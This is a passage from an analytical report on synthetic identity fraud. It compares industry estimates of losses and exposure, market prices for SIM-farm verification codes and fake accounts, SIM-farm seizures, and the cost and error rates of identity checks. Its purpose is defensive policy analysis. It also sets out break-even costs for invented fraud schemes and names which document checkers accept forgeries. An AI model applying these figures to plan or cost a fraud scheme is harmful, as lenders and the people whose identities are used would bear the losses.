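The first column comes from TransUnion's successive announcements, including TransUnion (2024) for the end of 2023 and TransUnion's *What is Synthetic Identity Fraud?* for the end of 2024. The mid-2024 figure comes from Digital Transactions' *The Threat From Synthetic Identity Fraud Remains Potent, TransUnion Finds*. The revised figures come from TransUnion's *H2 2025 Update* (2025) and *H1 2026 Update*. Both describe the formula as proprietary, and neither explains the revisions. TransUnion may have adjusted the formula or cleared some suspected borrowers once it knew more about them.

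The fall from $3.3 billion to $2.4 billion is partly a result of revision. When both figures come from TransUnion's newer series, the drop is about $0.7 billion instead of $0.9 billion, or 23 percent instead of 27. Most of that smaller drop is in auto loans, which fell from $2.0 billion to $1.5 billion. If TransUnion keeps revising its figures downwards, the $2.4 billion will shrink too.

A real fall in exposure could still be bad news, because TransUnion counts open accounts. Exposure therefore drops when lenders write off a wave of bust-outs, as well as when fraudsters open fewer accounts. TransUnion also suggests that fraudsters are moving to less prepared industries outside its four types of credit. Pogorelec (2026), in *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure*, gives examples of what one invented person might be used to get, such as a buy now, pay later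 loan, a phone contract with a handset, or an online betting account.

Pogorelec says the $2.4 billion is a potential loss, not money already gone. Digital Transactions' *Synthetic Identity Tops the Hit Parade of Tactics To Commit Digital Fraud* was less careful. It reported the exposure at the end of 2023 as fraud "totaling $3.1 billion in 2023" and gave the 2020 figure as $1.9 million instead of $1.9 billion.

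### Checking the estimates against each other

Exposure is measured at one moment and losses over a year, but an analyst can still check whether the two are consistent. Lenders carry an abandoned card debt for about six months before writing it off. If fraudsters cost unsecured lenders $2.94 billion in 2025, as Datos Insights estimates, about $1.5 billion of abandoned debt should have been on lenders' books at any given time. TransUnion's figure for all exposure outside auto loans was only about $1.0 billion at the end of 2025, including credit not yet drawn.

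The same test gives a wider gap for the older figures. Auriemma's figure of $6 billion a year would leave about $3 billion of abandoned debt on the books, but TransUnion's balances outside auto loans came to roughly $0.4 billion in the third quarter of 2018.

Some of the difference may come from scope, or from TransUnion dropping accounts soon after they fall behind. More likely, the companies flag different borrowers. TransUnion's model may miss many synthetic identities, or the consultants may attribute too much ordinary bad debt to fraud. The test doesn't show which is true, but it does show that TransUnion's exposure can't be read as a ceiling on lenders' annual losses.

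FiVerity's $35 billion is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It exceeds the roughly $30 billion in total credit losses that Auriemma's figures imply for 2016. Lending has grown since then, but a figure that large would still mean either that synthetic identities caused a very large share of American bad debt or that FiVerity counts much more than lenders' losses.

### An eightfold rise and a falling rate

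LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which screens online transactions for fraud, reported that the frequency of synthetic identity fraud increased eightfold in 2025 and that it now makes up 11 percent of all reported fraud (Biometric Update, *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025*). The rate of synthetic identity fraud at SentiLink, which checks applications for lenders, fell that year.

| Company | What it measures | Recent change | What it sells |
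|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Synthetic share of fraud reported by online businesses worldwide | Eightfold rise in 2025, to 11 percent | Fraud screening of online transactions |
| SentiLink | Synthetic share of applications for new accounts | From about 67 to 48 basis points during the second half of 2025, and a further decline during the first half of 2026 | Fraud detection for lenders and other firms |
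| TransUnion | Credit open to suspected synthetic identities in four types of US lending | From $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $2.4 billion in mid-2026 | Credit reports and fraud scores |

The SentiLink figures come from two of the company's own articles. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) gives an average synthetic rate of 58 basis points, or roughly 1.4 million of more than 236 million applications. Identity theft was almost ten times as common. *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (SentiLink, 2026) reports that the synthetic rate fell during the first half of 2026 and was lower than a year earlier. The decline is modest, since the rate was still within the range of 50 to 90 basis points that the company has found in all its reports.

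SentiLink gives each application a probability of being synthetic, based on how earlier accounts turned out, and calculates the rate of synthetic applications from those probabilities. It doesn't wait for confirmed cases because charge-offs come months or years after an application, and lenders confirm fraud later still, if at all. Suppose 990 of 1,000 applicants each have a probability of 0.1 percent and the other ten each have a probability of 48 percent. The expected number of synthetic applicants is 5.8, or 58 basis points, although SentiLink could not say for certain that any particular applicant was synthetic.

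This method gives recent figures, but they depend on the model. If fraudsters learned to make fake identities look more like real customers, the model's fraud probabilities would fall, and so would the published rate. The mistake could show up only in later charge-offs. Fraudsters may also avoid lenders that use SentiLink. Because the rate is a share of applications, it drops whenever genuine applications grow faster than fake ones.

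The LexisNexis figure has a different denominator, the number of reported frauds. Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) describes the 11 percent as the result of the eightfold increase, which would put the share at about 1.4 percent in 2024. A share can jump that far just because the group of reporting businesses changes. Suppose businesses reported 1,000 frauds in 2024, of which 14 were synthetic. The next year they report the same numbers, but a new client adds 108 synthetic cases, so the share rises to 122 out of 1,108, or 11 percent.

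Something like this may have happened in Latin America. LexisNexis links the region's strong rise to the growth of legal online gambling. Biometric Update writes that Latin America accounts for "nearly half of all theft", which could mean that the region has nearly half of the world's synthetic cases or that synthetic cases make up nearly half of the region's fraud. At least on the first reading, much of the rise took place outside the United States, some of it at betting sites, where the payout may be a sign-up bonus rather than a $15,000 loan. Synthetic fraud can rise worldwide while the American rate falls.

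The share of fraud attributed to synthetic identities depends heavily on which company collects the data. In 2023, TransUnion reported that synthetic identities made up 6.1 percent of the digital fraud its clients identified globally. In its global ranking for 2025, they were no longer among the five most common types, and the fifth accounted for 1.4 percent. LexisNexis, which uses a similar kind of network, found 11 percent in the same year.

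The calculation can also change without notice. For scams that trick people into handing over money or account access, TransUnion gave a share of 1.84 percent for the first half of 2025 and 17.01 percent for the full year. The second figure is about nine times the first, but TransUnion reports that the share grew by only 27 percent from 2024 to 2025, so it must have calculated the two figures differently. A sharp rise in a share is therefore a reason to check the method before concluding that fraudsters have become more active.

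Attempt rates and account-opening rates also measure different things. In the first half of 2024, TransUnion linked 0.20 percent of newly opened US accounts to synthetic identities, as Digital Transactions reports. SentiLink's 0.58 percent is a share of all applications, approved or not. If both companies had looked at the same applicants, lenders would be approving synthetic applicants about a third as often as everyone else. The two figures come from different years, products and models, so this ratio is only a rough indication of p. Still, applying SentiLink's rate to approved accounts would probably overstate losses.

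### Surveys and sellers

Auriemma and Datos Insights sell advice, and the other companies in this section sell fraud protection. Their commercial interests affect which numbers they publish and what they put beside them, though this doesn't mean they invent numbers. In its sales guide, TransUnion quotes the $2.4 billion next to a warning that losses will probably grow, but leaves out that exposure had fallen from $3.1 billion in 18 months. TransUnion released new scores for synthetic fraud and credit washing in the same month that the guide's figures appeared (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*).

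A company's figure deserves somewhat more trust when it goes against the company's interest. SentiLink would benefit from alarm about synthetic identities, but it reports a falling rate.

In a 2025 TransUnion survey of 200 US managers at large consumer businesses, 24 percent said synthetic identity fraud was their main source of fraud losses. That is about 48 people, and the margin of error is six percentage points either way. The survey also gives a company that lost $1 million the same weight as one that lost $100 million. Managers whose companies book synthetic losses as bad debt can't know how large those losses are. TransUnion's guide the following year gives 18 percent for the same question, but that figure covers several countries. The comparable figure for 2025 is the international one, 20 percent.

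Surveys that ask about money can be wrong by much more. TransUnion estimated from a survey that US consumers lost $99 billion to digital fraud in 2025. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) says the US Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints, counted $15.9 billion. The commission's total is too low because it misses everyone who doesn't report. But TransUnion asked only 1,000 Americans, so each one represents about 260,000 adults. If one person wrongly reports a loss of $10,000, a national total scaled up from those answers rises by $2.6 billion. Nobody can report a negative loss, so mistakes of this kind mostly push the total up.

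### Choosing a figure

An amount per case is more useful for the profit calculation than any national total, because V is the payout from one success. National totals help show whether a scheme has room to grow. An analyst who needs a total for unsecured lending can start from Datos Insights' $2.94 billion and check whether the conclusion still holds at $1 billion and at $6 billion, the levels that TransUnion's and Auriemma's figures suggest. For changes over time, following the latest revised version of one company's series is safer than combining figures from several companies.

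| Purpose | Figure to use | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from one successful credit application (V) | About $8,000 per card in the 2013 case, or Auriemma's $15,000 per case for 2016 | Using an amount per identity with a cost per application, or forgetting the cash-out loss |
| Yearly US losses on unsecured credit | Datos Insights: $2.94 billion for 2025 | Treating the rise since 2020 as a measured trend, or assuming that auto loans are included |
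| Total credit open to suspected synthetic borrowers, drawn or not | TransUnion: $2.4 billion in mid-2026 | Calling it stolen money, or comparing it with the unrevised $3.3 billion |
| How often synthetic applicants try to open accounts | SentiLink: 58 basis points in late 2025 | Reading it as the success rate, or as a count of attempts |
| Which kinds of fraud online businesses report worldwide | LexisNexis: 11 percent in 2025 | Reading the eightfold rise as growth in US losses |
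| A high case for testing a conclusion | FiVerity: $20 billion, or $35 billion for 2023 | Crediting the estimate to the Federal Reserve, or joining it to Auriemma's to show growth |
| What fraud managers worry about | TransUnion's survey: 24 percent of US respondents in 2025 | Treating the percentage as a share of losses |

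## What one attempt costs in the market for fake accounts

An attacker's profit depends on the payout and on c, the cost of an attempt. Analysts can observe much of c directly because sellers advertise their prices. The best-documented item is a phone code. Most online services text a code to each new user and open the account when the user types it in, which should tie the account to a person with a phone. Some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards, in what is called a SIM farm, and sell the codes that arrive on them to people who want accounts in other names.

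### A daily price for phone codes

In July 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge began recording these prices daily in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries and territories. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the first year's results.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. From these it chose sellers that publish their prices and stock, and whose codes seemed of similar quality. The index uses data from four of them at any one time. For each combination of country and platform, a script collects the price of a code and the number on offer. The published averages give more weight to combinations with more stock.

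Average code prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, differ about sixtyfold between countries. The last column applies these prices to Scheme A, the invented quick scheme that yields $240 of usable cash per success, assuming the code is its only cost.

| Country | Average price of a code | Success rate at which Scheme A breaks even |
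|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 2.1% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 1.4% |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.11% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.04% |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.03% |

Scheme A would make money with American or British phone numbers and lose money with Japanese or Australian ones, at its assumed success rate of 1 percent.

Samuel Woolley, an academic at the University of Pittsburgh who reviewed the Science paper, called the method sound, according to The Jerusalem Post. One of the four sellers objected to having its business described as a grey market and said it operates legally and serves testers and marketers, among others.

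The index averages asking prices, weighted by how many codes are in stock instead of how many people buy. Suppose sellers offer 900 codes at $0.05 and 100 codes at $1. The weighted average is $0.145, but if customers buy 50 of each, they pay $0.525 on average. Descriptions of a "typical" price vary for this kind of reason. COTSI puts it at around 50 cents, and The Jerusalem Post at less than 30. An analyst should use the price for the particular country and platform, and the average only when neither is known.

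### The price of an account that works

A code does not always produce an account. When the Cambridge researchers bought codes to open American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now block them, so sellers with physical SIM cards do better.

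The effective price is the listed price divided by the success rate. If both sellers charged the American average of $0.26, the effective price would be

$0.26 ÷ 0.21 = $1.24 with the first seller

$0.26 ÷ 0.90 = $0.29 with the second

The first seller would have to charge less than a quarter of the second seller's price to be the better buy. Even at $0.10 a code, each working account would cost $0.48. The gap widens when failed tries also waste labour and other inputs. If these cost another $0.10 per try, a working account costs $0.95 from the $0.10 seller and $0.40 from the $0.26 seller. Refunds for failed codes cover the price of the codes but not the wasted labour and other inputs.

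Using the effective price with p in the profit calculation counts failed sign-ups twice, because both already account for them. Suppose a fraudster makes 1,000 tries at $0.26 with the first seller and gets 210 accounts, one in ten of which pays out. The 21 payouts cost $260, or $12.38 each. Dividing the listed price by the share of tries that pay ($0.26 ÷ 0.021) gives this figure, as does dividing the effective price by the share of accounts that pay ($1.24 ÷ 0.10). Dividing the effective price by 0.021 instead gives about $59.

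A fake account also has to survive long enough to be useful. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence paid for likes, comments and followers on its own posts in autumn 2025. The centre identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them and checked five weeks later how many still existed. It also recorded the prices of ready-made accounts. Dividing the price by the share that survived gives a rough price per surviving account.

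| Platform | Ready-made account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |

An X account costs less than a fifth as much as a TikTok account, but the two cost nearly the same once removals are included. The last column is approximate because the centre did not record prices for the accounts that delivered the likes and comments, and an account that stays quiet may last longer. How much removal matters also depends on the buyer's purpose. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, the fake likes and comments stayed up after the accounts behind them were gone.

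### How one SIM card pays for many accounts

Some ready-made accounts cost less than the verification code needed to open them. An Instagram account sold for under one euro cent in 2025, while the average Instagram code in the index cost $0.10. Sellers can charge so little because one SIM card can receive codes for many accounts.

Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from the codes most in demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest. Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025), gives prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025. A WhatsApp code cost $1.42 and a Telegram code $0.66. If the card cost the seller $2, an invented figure, those two sales would repay it by bringing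 in $2.08. The card could then supply codes for the delivery service Lalamove at $0.80, Facebook at $0.18, TikTok at $0.13, WeChat at $0.08, Google and X at $0.05 each, and Discord at $0.01. These seven sales would add $1.30 at almost no extra cost.

The Discord buyer therefore pays one cent per account to use a $2 card. An analyst who assumed one card per account would overestimate this cost by a factor of 200.

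Platforms often let one number open several accounts as well, which spreads the cost further. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out by how much. If a card costs K, supports m accounts, and each account needs a further e that cannot be shared, the cost per account is

K ÷ m + e

when every card is full. If each account had its own card, it would cost K + e. The ratio between the two can never exceed m.

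To test the formula, Maleki and colleagues used 2013 and 2014 prices from a Google study of phone verification. A code cost $0.14, a SIM card bought in bulk cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and each card supported at least five accounts. The other inputs came to $0.0057 per account. An account that needed its own code or card thus cost at least $0.1457. With five accounts on a card, the cost per account fell to $0.034 for the cheapest cards and $0.090 for the most expensive. Estimating the cost account by account therefore overstated it by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. When they replaced the old code price with the Cambridge averages for the United States and Britain, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. The true factor may be larger, because a card could support more than the five accounts observed in Google's data.

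Raising the price of a card adds little to the cost of each account when the card serves many. If a card serves 100 accounts, a $1 increase adds one cent per account, whereas a $1 increase in e adds the full dollar.

Equipment is another fixed cost, and a seller needs many customers to cover it. Sellers of fake engagement, a related trade, don't seem to earn much. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced the payments in the NATO centre's experiment, estimated that one Russia-based seller received $265,261 in cryptocurrency between November 2023 and November 2025 and that a British one received $123,714. That is about $130,000 and $60,000 a year before expenses. The tracing may have missed other wallets, but the amounts are consistent with competition having removed most of the profit from the trade.

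### Why prices differ by country and platform

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. Sellers there probably also spread the cost of each card over fewer codes, which would widen the price gap with other countries. A seller who pays $2 for a card and sells 20 codes from it needs an average of $0.10 per code to break even, while one who pays $20 and sells only four codes needs $5. Identification rules also limit how many cards one person can collect, so few sellers compete and prices can stay well above cost.

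Changes in the law should affect the prices in the index. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers suspended Russian codes in September 2025, although sellers based in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has planned new rules for mobile operators to take effect alongside the ban. The British average of $0.10 is a baseline for judging whether these measures raise the cost of an attempt.

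A high price for phone numbers in one country protects a platform only if the platform treats foreign numbers differently. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. For such a platform, the relevant price is the lowest in any country for a number that gives a working account. An American lender is more likely to be suspicious of a foreign number, so the US price is a better guide to the cost of a fraudulent credit application.

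WhatsApp codes cost $1.02 on average worldwide and Telegram codes $0.89, compared with $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify. The Jerusalem Post found a larger gap for American numbers, at about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggests that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly. Demand probably matters too, since recipients of WhatsApp and Telegram messages can see the sender's number and its country code, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

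The Cambridge team examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of a code rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns were buying local numbers, but did not observe the buyers. Sellers may instead have raised prices in anticipation of demand. Either way, the rise suggests that sellers cannot add local numbers instantly, because otherwise a rival could undercut the higher price. The increase added only about $153 to the cost of a thousand WhatsApp accounts.

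Some researchers also use prices as a measure of a platform's defences. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, suggested that YouTube's high code prices might signal stronger protection. The centre's experiment a year later only partly supports this. Facebook and Bluesky suspended automatically created accounts at once, and accounts there were fairly expensive. But X and Instagram accounts were the cheapest of all, even though those platforms put up more obstacles to automatic sign-ups than TikTok and YouTube did. Demand and the stock of old accounts can hide the effect of a good defence, so an analyst should look at success rates along with prices. Tighter checks should raise the price and lower the success rate, while higher demand should raise the price and shrink stock but leave the success rate about the same.

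### Puzzles, email addresses and labour

Many sign-up pages also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. In the 2013–14 prices, human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand puzzles, and email accounts cost $5 per thousand. Maleki and colleagues also cite Motoyama and colleagues (2010), on puzzle-solving services, and Thomas and colleagues (2013), on the market for Twitter accounts, as evidence that identities are cheap in bulk.

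A puzzle and an email address together cost about half a cent. An American phone code costs $0.26, or 98 percent of the total of just under $0.27. Even if puzzle prices rose tenfold, the total would rise by less than a cent.

Labour can cost much more. A person paid $3 an hour who spends five minutes on each sign-up adds $0.25, nearly as much as the American phone code and more than twice as much as the British one. A script that fills in the form cuts this to almost nothing for simple accounts, so the phone code makes up most of c only where sign-up is already automated.

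The price of a ready-made account includes all these inputs, so it provides a check on the sum. It fell on most platforms between 2022 and 2024, with X accounts becoming more than four times cheaper, and then rose on every platform in 2025.

### The scale of seized SIM farms

These operations can be large. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia seized 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that run many SIM cards at once) containing 40,000 cards. The service that used them offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries and could register accounts on more than 160 online services, according to the Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. Police estimate that customers created about 50 million accounts with it.

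Fifty million accounts would be 1,250 for each of the 40,000 seized cards. If each card opened one account on each of 160 services, 40,000 cards would produce only 6.4 million accounts, and 50 million would take more than 300,000 cards. The operators had evidently used many more cards over time or reused cards on the same platforms. Europol also seized hundreds of thousands of other SIM cards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*, so the estimate is plausible.

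The police also linked the service to at least 3,200 victims in Latvia and Austria, who lost nearly €5 million. That is one known victim for every 15,600 accounts, and a loss of about €1,500 per victim but only €0.10 per account. At British or American code prices, customers would have spent at least roughly as much on the codes as the known victims lost. The known losses are surely incomplete, since investigators cannot trace 50 million accounts and most of the world's victims would not appear in a Latvian case. Many of the accounts probably had other uses, such as spam or fake reviews. Still, the figures suggest that the average bare account earns very little and that a small minority cause most of the harm.

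The trade continued in Latvia. In late September 2026, police in Riga seized another 150 SIM boxes with about 4,450 active cards, and cryptocurrency worth about €60,000, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). Investigators suspect that the cryptocurrency was payment for the service but are still examining its source. It amounts to about €13 per card, or some 130 codes at €0.10 each, a plausible number of sales if one card can serve hundreds of platforms.

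American seizures have been even larger. Federal agents took about 300,000 SIM cards and hundreds of servers from six vacant offices and apartments around New York and in New Jersey (HSToday, *Homeland Security Uncovers Massive Expansion of Telecom Plot*). The authorities described the equipment as a threat to the phone network, so its capacity does not measure the trade in fake accounts. A nationwide operation against SIM boxes followed from 22 June to 10 July 2026 (HSToday, *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown*). In Britain, the operator VodafoneThree has begun sharing intelligence with the National Crime Agency to locate SIM farms (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*).

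Seizing a farm changes the profit calculation only if it makes codes more expensive or less reliable. The sellers in the Cambridge index keep millions of codes in stock for Britain and the United States, so a farm can close without causing a shortage.

### A bare account and an identity that can borrow

A phone-verified account lets its owner log in, and accounts that can do more cost more. The NATO centre also bought accounts already set up to run advertisements, which cost euros rather than the cents charged for ordinary accounts. The price gap was largest on YouTube.

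Accounts with an audience cost more still, but their asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces in the first half of 2024. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) reports 25,404 listings on one marketplace, with asking prices totalling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. Only 1,590 sales had disclosed amounts, and these totalled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Some of this twentyfold difference may arise because cheaper accounts sell more often and many sales take place in private.

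None of these accounts comes with the credit record or documents that a lender may want. Forged documents have no price series like the Cambridge index, so an analyst has to treat their cost as unknown and calculate how high it would need to be to make each scheme unprofitable. Scheme A has an expected take of $2.40 per attempt and spends $0.27 on other inputs, so it would lose money if documents cost more than $2.13 per attempt. Scheme B, the slow credit scheme, earned $55 per application after the costs of upkeep and waiting. If the fraudster could use one document for all ten applications that lead to a first account, the document would have to cost $550 to eliminate the profit.

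Under the same invented figures, the average identity with a first account eventually brings in $1,800 of usable cash, which is worth $800 today because of the wait and $600 after upkeep. A fraudster might pay up to $600 for a ready-made identity, about 2,300 times the price of an American phone code. If each of the ten applications needed a new code from the seller with a 21 percent success rate, the codes would cost $12.40 in total, so free codes would save the fraudster about 2 percent of the identity's value.

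## What identity checks cost the attacker and the defender

An identity check can cut a fraudster's profit by raising the cost per attempt, c, as a phone code does, or by lowering the success rate, p, as a search of official records does when it finds no such person. The defender, meaning the lender, platform or agency that runs the check, pays a fee for each applicant and loses real customers who fail the check or give up halfway. The loss from those customers can be much larger than the fee.

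Suppose a check costs the fraudster an extra $0.25 per attempt and lets half of the fraudulent attempts through. In Scheme A, the invented quick scheme, each attempt cost $0.50 and 1% succeeded, so each success cost $50. With the check, each success costs $0.75 ÷ (1% × 50%), or $150, which is still less than the $240 of usable cash it yields. If the check lets only 30% through, each success costs $250 and the scheme loses money.

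### Codes and record matches

Sending a text-message code to verify a sign-up can cost the platform more than the fraudster pays to receive it. Plivo, a messaging company that competes with Twilio, puts Twilio's charges for sending 100,000 codes a month to Russian numbers at $5,000 for the verification service and $70,960 for the messages, or $0.76 per code. In the year to July 2025, fraudsters could buy a code on a Russian number for $0.08 on average. Message charges vary by country, so the gap will often be smaller.

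A database match compares what the applicant typed with commercial records. Twilio charges $0.10 to check a user's details against records of who owns the phone number (*Lookup API Pricing*). A rented number should often fail this check because it belongs to a SIM farm. Broader checks cost more. In July 2026, the compliance software company Sovos lowered its price for an age check by the identity firm IDology to $0.45 (Sovos, 2026).

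Lenders pay a yearly subscription to check with the government whether a name, Social Security number and birth date belong together. These are some of the twelve price tiers in the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*.

| Checks a year | Yearly fee | Fee per check at full use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | $5,100 | $0.51 |
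| Up to 1 million | $470,000 | $0.47 |
| Up to 10 million | $3,206,250 | $0.32 |
| Up to 25 million | $5,165,625 | $0.21 |
| Up to 200 million | $5,878,125 | $0.03 |

Small lenders pay far more per check if they subscribe directly. A credit union with 500 applications a year would pay $10.20 for each. A lender that makes 10,001 checks moves up a tier and pays $3.71 for each. Small lenders can instead go through an intermediary that spreads one subscription over many clients.

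The top tier cost $8.25 million in April 2024, according to BankersOnline's *Social Security changes pricing tiers for verification service* (2024), and the fee has since fallen by 29 percent. In its *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025), the Social Security Administration projects 21 subscribers, 68 million checks a year and operating costs of about $4 million. The agency expects to recover its development costs by fiscal year 2027 and then charge only for operation, which would be about $0.06 per check. Wider use would spread the cost over more checks, but officials told GAO that they did not plan significant steps to encourage it.

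Real customers sometimes fail record matches because of a name variation, such as Bob for Robert, and the Federal Reserve notes that customers can find such errors hard to correct. The government's match also shows which detail failed, so a lender can ask the customer what name is on their Social Security card.

Identity matching pushes fraudsters towards using a real person's complete details, which may cost only a little more than a stolen number. But the victim may complain before the credit line has grown, so matching hurts a slow scheme by more than the extra cost of the data.

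### Documents, faces and staff

In a document check, the applicant photographs an identity card and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Many services add a liveness test, which looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera.

Federal agencies can buy this check from Login.gov, a sign-in service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Under prices set in July 2024, agencies paid $3 per active user in the year of the check and $1 in each of the next four years, according to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025). The earlier price was $5. In its newsletter for agencies, *Lower pricing effective in July* (2026), Login.gov announced another cut but did not publish the new prices.

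Experian, ID.me, LexisNexis and Okta, the four commercial vendors GAO asked, refused to disclose their prices. Agencies reported spending about $209 million on these vendors over four years and having about 60 million users, or roughly $3.50 per user. That average includes ordinary log-ins as well as identity checks, so a full check may well cost more.

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, measured how often such systems refuse real people. Working with GSA, they had 3,991 people try five commercial systems on their own phones with their own identity cards. Four systems refused between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of these genuine applicants, and the fifth refused 53.1 percent. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not retake a bad photograph as a real applicant might. But the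 study also left out people who abandoned it, some for technical reasons.

One identity-check system rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at an unusually low rate.

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the parts of such systems separately at a facility in Maryland. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a draft industry standard, defines rates for the two kinds of error that document checkers make. The false accept rate is the share of checks on forged or altered documents that confirm them as genuine. The false reject rate is the share of checks on genuine documents that reject them.

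Only one of seven document checkers met the DHS minimum standard for both the share of genuine documents refused and the share of fakes accepted, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Its maker, Microblink, reports that it refused 3.15 percent of genuine documents and accepted 0.88 percent of fakes. Another system refused 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. A third refused more than 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted over 10 percent of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

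Liveness tests did somewhat better. DHS tested 18, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best one that required no user action took 2.3 seconds, refused fewer than 0.5 percent of real people and accepted 1.7 percent of attacks. One that required interaction stopped every attack but refused about 6 percent of real people. Matching the selfie to the document was the easiest step, and 10 of 16 systems met all the minimums, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

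The best document and liveness results together give a refusal rate below 4 percent before the face match, compared with at least 10.5 percent in the GSA study. Poor lighting, unfamiliar software and a wider range of phones probably explain part of the difference, so the higher figures are a safer guide for a service that people use at home.

Figures from services in use are harder to interpret. ID.me, which checks taxpayers' identities for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), says that by 2022 it had raised the pass rate from 40 percent under the previous system to over 70 percent (Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*). Those who didn't pass presumably include fraudsters, people who gave up, and genuine applicants the software rejected. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) official said the IRS had set no goals that would show whether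 70 percent is good enough (Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing*). The Small Business Administration reported that 30 to 40 percent of attempts to create a Login.gov account failed (MeriTalk's *GAO prods GSA to address agency concerns with Login.gov*).

People who cannot pass an online identity check can see a member of staff instead. Login.gov users can take their identity card to any of more than 18,000 post offices, where a clerk compares the photograph with the person. More than 99 percent of Americans live within ten miles of a post office, according to GSA. ID.me also offers video calls with staff. Neither service has a published price for these checks alone.

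The table puts the checks in order, from those that only test a phone number to those that require a person to appear.

| Check | Defender's fee per applicant | Real applicants refused or lost | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | $0.05 at Twilio, plus the message | No published rate | A code, about $0.26 in the US, for each sign-up |
| Commercial database match | $0.10 to $0.45 | No published rate | Details that match a record, price unknown |
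| Social Security match | $0.03 to $0.51 at full use | No published rate | A real person's matching details, price unknown |
| Document with selfie | $3 in the first year at Login.gov's 2024 price | 10.5% to 15.8% for four systems, 53.1% for a fifth | A convincing document and face, price unknown |
| Video call with staff or in-person visit | No separate published price | No published rate | A person willing to appear each time, price unknown |

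Moving from a record match to a document check raises the fee by two or three dollars. A lender that earns $100 from each genuine customer would also lose an average of $10.50 per genuine applicant if it refused 10.5 percent of them.

### When phone numbers became almost free

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, is the Google study that supplied the 2013–14 prices for phone codes. It also recorded how the price of fake accounts changed when one check weakened and then recovered. The researchers tracked the public prices of 14 sellers and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them. These accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without phone verification.

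All the purchased accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 percent of them within a month. At that rate, a buyer who paid $85 for 1,000 accounts would have 320 left, at about $0.27 each. The cheapest accounts probably had a lower survival rate, because the researchers found that price reflected quality.

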